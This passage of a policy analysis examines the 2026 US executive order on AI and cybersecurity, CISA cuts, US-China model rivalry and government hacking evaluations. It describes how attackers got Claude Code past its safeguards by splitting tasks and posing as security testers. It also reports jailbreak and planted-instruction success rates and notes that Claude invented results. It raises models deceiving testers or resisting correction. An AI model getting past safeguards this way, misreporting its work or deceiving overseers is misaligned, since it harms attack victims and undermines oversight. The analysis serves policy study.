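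Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). That is why it needed no new law, but it is also the program's main weakness, because a software company can decline to write a patch and a water utility can decline to install one.

Mayer Brown says the White House also left other questions open, including who takes part, how long participants keep a finding to themselves, and what happens to CISA's own system for disclosing vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the program to help organizations decide what to patch first.

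Existing procedures may also be too slow. Jordan Rae Kelly, the former National Security Council official, gave CyberScoop the example of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether the government should disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. The process could take days or weeks, which Kelly thinks is no longer practical when a model finds a vulnerability in seconds and an attacker uses it within minutes.

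Michael Daniel, the White House cyber coordinator under President Barack Obama, told CyberScoop that it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing" even when AI tools do it, or that there may be something fundamentally different about it. The fit with existing agencies and laws explains government action much better if AI phishing is still ordinary phishing, because experience with ordinary hacking is less useful the more AI changes how hacking works.

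### Prosecuting hackers who use AI

In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers or damage them, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. A president cannot create a federal crime, so he relied on laws that Congress had already passed and cited three of them:

- 18 U.S.C. 1028 covers fraud involving identity documents and other people's identities.
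- 18 U.S.C. 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers breaking into computers and damaging them.
- 18 U.S.C. 1343 covers wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property.

Prosecutors do not need these laws to mention AI, because stealing data with a model's help is the same crime as stealing it with hand-written code. Section 4 therefore fits existing institutions better than any other part of the order, but it is hard to say what the section changed. Prosecutors could have brought the same cases a year earlier, and Trump gave them no new money or staff for the purpose. Giving these cases a higher priority also does not help much with hackers in countries that will not extradite them.

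The FBI released a new cyber strategy in September 2026 that deals with hackers who use AI. Alongside it, the bureau advised organizations to patch continuously, based on risk, instead of once a quarter (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

Sections 2 and 4 are almost entirely about computers that need defending or people who attack them. AI developers appear mainly as volunteers in the clearinghouse. The existing agencies had strong powers over federal networks and criminals but very little over AI companies, which suited a government that had promised to leave those companies alone.

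### What action on loss of control would have required

If officials had decided in June 2026 to treat loss of control the same way, they would have had trouble finding a crime to prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose model breaks into a network against the developer's wishes has probably done neither.

The federal government would also have had to decide which agency should step in if a model acted against its operators' instructions. CAISI could test models by agreement with their developers, but it had no power to intervene in such a case, and no other federal agency was responsible for doing so.

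Companies also had no federal equivalent of the CVE list for reporting cases in which a model deceived its testers or resisted correction. For hacking, Congress had gone further than a list and passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents. CISA was finalizing the regulation to implement it in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). A government opposed to regulation was therefore preparing a mandatory reporting rule for private companies because Congress had already required one.

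A software vulnerability is also usually easier to repair than a model's tendency to deceive its testers. The vulnerability usually sits in a particular piece of code, so an engineer can change the code and then try the attack again. Nobody can point to the line that makes a model deceptive. Its developer can retrain it, but may be unable to tell whether the tendency has gone or the model has learned to hide it.

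The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Trump's officials were unlikely to ask Congress for such a body.

Hacking fitted existing agencies and laws better than other AI risks did, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to report tests of whether their models could copy themselves. Trump's review of frontier models needed a new classified test, so officials were willing to create new tools when they wanted to.

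CSIS supports that review and recommends widening it to cover biological and nuclear weapons, and models that manipulate their evaluators or copy themselves onto other servers. This would require more kinds of tests and more people who know how to run them, but not necessarily another agency. Officials could therefore have taken a first step on loss of control with fairly little institutional change.

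Biological weapons are harder to explain by their fit with existing laws and agencies. Federal law has banned them for decades, and health and agriculture officials already oversee laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. If that fit were enough to bring a risk under review, the review should have covered biological risks as well.

Defenders can use a few weeks' head start to find and patch flaws. Thirty days' notice that a model gives good advice about pathogens is much less useful, because vaccines and treatments usually take far longer to develop. The availability of a quick remedy is a better explanation than the existence of cyber agencies for why only hacking triggers the 30-day review. This is an inference from how the review works, and the order does not give it as a reason.

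### Cuts at CISA

Officials were trying to shrink CISA while giving it new work. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting the agency's staff from 3,732 to 2,649 and its budget by $495 million, according to eSecurity Planet's *Trump's 2026 Budget Guts CISA* (2025). Congress resisted, and the budget cut ended up at about $135 million, according to SecurityWeek.

Even so, by mid-2025 CISA had lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, according to a letter from House Democrats that Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) published. The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* reports that the agency's red team, which looked for weaknesses by attacking networks as an intruder would, no longer existed.

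In April 2026 the White House asked for a further cut of $707 million. The budget documents are inconsistent, and ASIS International found a cut of only about $360 million in the appendix. SecurityWeek puts the remaining budget at roughly $2 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) reports a fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion. The House Democrats wrote that the request would eliminate nearly 900 more positions.

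When Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin testified on June 3, the day after Trump signed the order, CISA had about 2,200 employees and his target was about 2,800, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*. So the department planned to rebuild part of the agency while the White House was still asking Congress to cut it.

Rebuilding had begun by then. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic revealed Mythos, the acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people, so alarm about that model cannot have prompted the plans. In late June, Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances by September.

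Experienced leaders are harder to replace. In June, five of CISA's ten regional directors were serving only as acting directors, according to Sen. Warner's office in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026). In October, the official who led the agency's response to vulnerabilities was about to leave, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026). The Senate never confirmed Sean Plankey, Trump's first nominee for permanent director, and in November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir. By then the agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026).

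The cuts also worked against one of the order's stated aims, which was to give state and local authorities better access to defensive tools. Mullin's predecessor, Kristi Noem, had ended federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns states and localities about threats. She had also barred them from using federal grants to pay for membership, Sen. Warner's office says. Warner is a Democrat and a critic of the cuts, but the department could easily deny such specific acts if they were untrue.

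The reasons for the cuts to CISA had little to do with ordinary hacking. The 2026 budget request targeted programs on election security, misinformation and outside engagement, according to SiliconANGLE. ASIS International notes that Trump had resented the agency since it contradicted his false claims of fraud in the 2020 election. His officials could think CISA had been a censor and still want federal networks patched. But they were willing to damage the country's main civilian cyber agency over a political grievance, so its capacity was probably not their top priority.

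Other agencies were also short of testing staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2025 that CAISI was struggling as NIST lost AI and cyber researchers. The Brennan Center says that the NSA avoided steep cuts but lost leaders in a political purge. It also says that Trump's order does not explain how the NSA or CISA will find people to test models. Money alone may not solve the shortage, because almost all of the few technical experts work in the private sector, according to CSIS.

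### The Treasury and the autumn task force

The 2025 AI Action Plan gave Homeland Security the lead on a center for sharing warnings about AI-related threats. A year later the Treasury got the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which does a similar job, and the White House did not explain why. At the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about protecting banks and the financial system, but Gold Eagle covers software used in every sector.

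The Brennan Center suggests that the Treasury was filling a leadership gap and argues that it lacks the expertise for the whole job. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage the program, but SC Media wrote that officials had not yet specified who would run it day to day. If officials had chosen an agency on relevant experience alone, they would probably have picked CISA.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that he put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It was to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. CISA already worked with those operators, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*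 (Geller, 2026) reported the next day that the agency had no announced role in the project.

Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts warned that this could hurt the group's work with infrastructure operators, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). CISA may have been helping without public mention. But the task force was also meant to consult consumers and religious organizations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026), so by October the government's interest in AI seems to have grown beyond what a cyber agency could handle.

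### Legal powers and working agencies

Staff cuts took CISA from 3,700 employees to 2,200 but did not change its legal powers, so it could still issue valid directives. Prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act whatever happened to CISA. The fit between hacking and existing agencies and laws therefore remains a good explanation of how the government acted. Officials who had promised not to regulate AI could use these powers without breaking that promise or losing much political support.

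The fit with existing agencies and laws is a poor explanation if it means that officials chose hacking because capable agencies were ready to deal with it. Officials had weakened the most obvious agency and then passed over it twice. When they wanted to restrict particular models in June 2026, they used export controls, which the Commerce Department administers and which are not part of cyber defense.

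The fit with existing agencies and laws also cannot explain why the order came only in June 2026. The criminal laws, the directives and the vulnerability databases were all in place in January 2025, and CISA had about a thousand more employees then.

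## China as a reason to act and a reason to hold back

Rivalry with China might explain the timing of the June 2026 order better than old laws and agencies do, because the argument from rivalry includes a deadline. Officials saw a "window of opportunity" after Anthropic revealed Mythos, writes Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, a former cyber strategist at the Defense Department. They believed that American companies and agencies could use the best models to fix as many software flaws as possible before adversaries had similar ones. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

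1. China is a capable hacking power.
2. AI will make its hackers more effective.
3. American models are better at hacking than Chinese ones, but only for a limited time.
4. Defenders can use that time to fix many of the flaws that Chinese hackers would otherwise exploit.

### Chinese hackers and AI

Few people in Washington dispute that Chinese hackers threaten American infrastructure. In a February 2024 warning that did not rest on claims about AI, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden inside the networks of American infrastructure operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

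The best-documented evidence for the second premise comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

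The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They built a system around it that split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, which looked innocent individually. They also told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. In one sequence, Claude took one to four hours to map a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

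That percentage measures labor, so it can be high even when the attacks are fairly ordinary. The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work, so someone had to check everything it claimed. The campaign is good evidence that AI lets a small team attack many targets at once, but much weaker evidence that AI gave China a new kind of attack.

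Anthropic linked the group to China with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). But Anthropic did not explain in its report how it identified the group, or include technical traces that outsiders could use to check the link.

The campaign also weakens the rest of the argument. Chinese models were months behind in September 2025, but these hackers had access to a leading American model. A technical lead gives defenders a head start only against people who cannot get the American models, and this group needed only a false story about security testing to get access.

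Chinese models create a separate danger because anyone can use them. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited in a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. The tool's origin is weak evidence of the attacker's, since a criminal in any country could have downloaded the tool.

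### How long the lead is

Published estimates of the American lead differ by a factor of three or so:

- In 2025 the House China committee put it closer to three months than to the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.
- Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has varied between 4 and 14 months.
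- CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind in general ability.
- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concerns hacking alone. The British institute found that the best open-weight models, both Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, or their models may have seen the answers in training. CAISI saw a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. Gaps given as percentages are even harder to interpret, because a small difference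 in scores can take many months to close. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) describes as near parity.

The British figure is the most relevant here because it measures hacking. On UK AISI's 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a whole company network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The institute cautioned that these results could not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump in ability that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

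In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities through practice. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at writing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

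Mythos was five months old by then, so Sacks's April forecast that Chinese open models would catch up in about six months had proved more accurate than the longer one from Anthropic's Jack Clark. The House chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. That is a little too strong if it means the lead has gone, because American companies had also advanced since April. But a hospital with unpatched servers is no safer because a still better American model exists that its attackers don't have. For this reason, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

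### Whether the time is long enough

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They did this through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos Preview with selected defenders. Anthropic also demonstrated the model to members of Congress in May. They concluded from the demonstration that federal agencies should be able to use advanced American models to find and patch flaws, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

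Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it, though, and many organizations take more than a month to repair even flaws already under attack. AI also makes repairs riskier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their source code but had not yet sent them to users. The attacks needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each to develop.

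So the fourth premise is the weakest. A few months is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself, if its developers stop revealing fixes early, but probably not enough for an old control system at a water plant, which may have no one to maintain it. Ferren wants the government to pay for testing such systems and widely used open-source software, because companies preparing to go public may stop funding that work.

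### The same lead as a reason to wait

In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order hours before the ceremony, telling reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Sacks had phoned him that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks warned that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and hand China the lead.

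Sacks's argument and the case for patching both assume that the United States is ahead for now. If the lead matters because it gives the country time to fix vulnerabilities, the government should use that time, but if it matters as an advantage in a race with China, the government should protect it, and a review that only American companies undergo looks like a mistake.

A longer review would use up more of the 4-to-7-month lead that the British institute measured. Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss a wait of up to 90 days before release, which is between two-fifths and three-quarters of that lead. The order that Trump eventually signed sets 30 days, which is between a seventh and a quarter. These fractions overstate the loss, because a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one, although it loses some sales and some experience with real users. Sacks's stronger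 point is that a voluntary 30-day review may become mandatory or longer. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that risk but think it is worth taking, because without an agreed procedure officials will make case-by-case deals with companies, or overreact after the first serious attack.

Trump signed the order less than two weeks after postponing it. The gap between American and Chinese models cannot have changed much in that time, so rivalry alone does not explain either decision. Rivalry may have mattered more as a justification. Stephen Pimentel, in Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), argues from the right that officials were counting on urgency, expertise and the "specter of Chinese technological rivalry" to make secret judgments by security agencies acceptable. This is plausible, since conservatives suspicious of those agencies would otherwise probably have opposed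 the order, but the argument does not explain why officials wanted the order in the first place.

### What CAISI's tests of Chinese models measure

The Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. For open-weight models, its testers usually download the parameters and run the model on their own servers. To compare models that took different sets of tests, they borrow a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

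P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. The testers use the results to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then convert the abilities into points. In the May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The testers calculate the lag in months by finding when American models were at the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

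Most of these evaluations covered hacking among other subjects. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with practice break-ins in late 2025, and it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets the patch and a vulnerable copy of the software, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over.

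| Chinese model | Hacking test | Its result | American results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, December 2025) | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5: 73.5%; Opus 4: 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, May 2026) | Capture-the-flag | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | GPT-5.5: 71%; Opus 4.6: 46% |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2%; GPT-5.5: 40.7% |
| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | Simulated network, 32 steps | 17 steps on average | 28.5 steps on average for the best models |

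Readers can treat CAISI's evaluation results as a measure of competitiveness, danger or both. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, emphasized competitiveness. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported prices and downloads as well as ability. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI's duties, as listed by NIST, also include assessing the international competition in AI and ensuring American dominance of technical standards.

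That first evaluation still contained real security findings. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were given. These weaknesses mostly endanger the people who use DeepSeek. The hacking scores are a more direct measure of whether it helps someone attack other people.

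By July 2026 the testers were paying more attention to that second danger. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking, and CAISI carried it out with a foreign partner that has no reason to promote American products. The results also show that Kimi K3 could be dangerous despite being far behind the best American models. On ExploitBench it never gained full control of a target, while those models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet in one of ten attempts it took over the entire simulated network. That network had no active defenders, which is also true of many small businesses.

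Low prices appeal to both businesses and criminals. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt on that network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although the extra attempts are of limited use if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. This is some reason to trust its hacking scores, however Lutnick interpreted them.

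The GLM-5.2 assessment also found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. This is only a warning sign, because the testers measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. Still, CAISI was collecting evidence on biological misuse of Chinese models a month after Trump had signed an order whose trigger covered only hacking.

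### Open-weight models and the August framework

In August 2026 the White House finished its detailed framework for reviewing models before release. The framework is not public, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The Chinese models officials talked about most, such as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, therefore fall outside it.

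This makes sense because the framework depends on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and as one person familiar with the discussions told Axios, "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy added that the framework was a way to cooperate before release, and that officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models. A review could also do little about a model people have already downloaded.

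Critics still saw a drawback to the omission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said it could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

The history of earlier proposals supports Chan. In 2025 officials considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. They also considered supply-chain rules, a public warning, and adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news site's account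 of Axios reporting, none of these went ahead at the time because some officials feared that overregulation would stifle innovation. When the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models in July 2026, Sacks objected that the leading closed labs were trying to use the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

A ban could also be nearly impossible to enforce, according to Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026), because anyone can download an open model, rename it and build it into another product. Being on the Entity List did not stop Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3. American businesses also have reason to resist a ban. Many prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), and the House investigators found no American open model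 that could compete on both price and performance. The companies they questioned about Chinese models included Airbnb and DoorDash.

Open models also help defenders. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models had refused to help. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026), published in *Just Security*, argues against both a ban and inaction. That position allows narrower measures, such as keeping particular models out of sensitive government systems.

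As a precaution, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's public release by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, a shorter version of what Trump asks of American developers in his order. Z.ai acknowledged that once the model was public, it would have no control over how people changed or used it. The House investigators estimate that removing the model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

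If rivalry with China were the main motive, one would expect the government to have preferred measures that hindered Chinese developers more than American ones. By the autumn of 2026, however, American developers faced the greater restrictions. Their models were subject to review before release, and in June the government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Meanwhile, anyone could download a Chinese model about as good at writing exploits as Mythos had been in April. Some of this was unavoidable, because the US government has much less control over a model file posted online than over American companies. But officials had also rejected measures they could have taken against Chinese models, and their stated concern was regulation rather than China.

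### Selling chips to a rival

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which still could not be sold there, but well ahead of what Chinese manufacturers could supply in large numbers.

Officials defended such sales by arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, which would use the money to improve its own chips. They also wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American hardware and software, a point Lutnick had made in July 2025 when defending sales of a weaker Nvidia chip. Critics in both parties replied that a shortage of computing power was one of the main constraints on Chinese developers. More chips would let them train stronger models and let hackers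 run more copies of those models at once.

House investigators had already found that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them restricted, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Ferren wants defenders to have wide access to American models, and he also wants the Commerce Department to close the loopholes that let Chinese firms get advanced chips. He sees no conflict between these aims, since patching faster and slowing China's progress both give defenders more time.

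The officials' theory of dependence resembles one the House investigators attribute to Beijing. The investigators cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Both governments may be right that cheap technology creates dependence, but dependence takes time to develop, whereas a Chinese developer can use a chip as soon as it is installed. For someone who values the American lead because it gives a few months to patch software, selling the chips is a bad trade unless Huawei could have supplied comparable ones in that time.

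The estimates of the lead cannot show whether the sales shortened it. The gap in hacking ability had narrowed by the summer of 2026, but the House investigators attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies had used networks of fake accounts to collect those outputs from American models, and a ban on chip sales would not have stopped them. The H200 decision does show that Trump was willing to risk some of the lead for revenue and market share, six months before he signed an order meant to make use of that lead.

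## Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order

Changes in AI models explain the timing of the June 2026 order better than existing laws or rivalry with China, both of which had changed less. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Eight weeks later, the US government, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, ordered its agencies to design a review of the companies' best models.

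### From a phone call to a signature

Sacks left his post as AI czar in March. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's commentary digest *AI*, thought his departure deprived Silicon Valley of one way to reach Trump.

About a week before Anthropic's announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and two security firms about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a call in April, after a White House briefing on Mythos had worried Vance, and also lists Elon Musk as a participant. These may have been two different calls. Either way, officials could have known about the model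 before the public did, because Anthropic said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them before the release, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

On April 7 Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and later models like it. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about the financial system, not the administration's court fight with Anthropic.

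Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic described the limited release as its own plan to give defenders a head start. Both accounts could be true, but Hassett's suggests that officials had some say over the release two months before any order gave them a formal role. TheWrap reports that the government also asked Anthropic to stop adding to the roughly 40 companies that had access.

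In May, leading developers made new agreements to let CAISI test models before release, and the draft order would mainly have added coordination between agencies, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had gone further in public, comparing their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

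On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Lennett names Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among those who had lobbied against the order overnight.

Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2, without a ceremony. The main difference was that the government would get a model up to 30 days early instead of up to 90. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

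### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, so the comparison with the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, is more informative than the general claim. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

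A second comparison used about a thousand open-source projects. The testers graded each crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 (an ordinary crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3. Mythos reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

The model also made the skill available to people who lack it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to run code on someone else's machine overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning. One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, which is low for this kind of work. It produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash the machine remotely.

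Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a government that wants American companies to build the most capable general models will also get better hacking tools.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of some findings, short fingerprints that will later show whether a document has changed since April. Outside contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

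Anthropic worried more about Mythos's ability to write exploits than its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit writing as one of the primary reasons for the limited release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides independent support for the distinction. It combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear jump.

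The evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same bugs if anyone had spent as much on the search. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that its maintainers had already checked with several other AI tools.

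### Measurements through December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute gave officials an assessment of Mythos independent of Anthropic's. Its testers used capture-the-flag puzzles and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In the simulated attack, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

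The testers concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the tests had no active defenders, and that the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. It scored 71.4% on the expert puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos, and took over the simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These differences are too small to rank the two models. Epoch AI found that several early comparisons had used either a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. It also found that the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much better at writing exploits.

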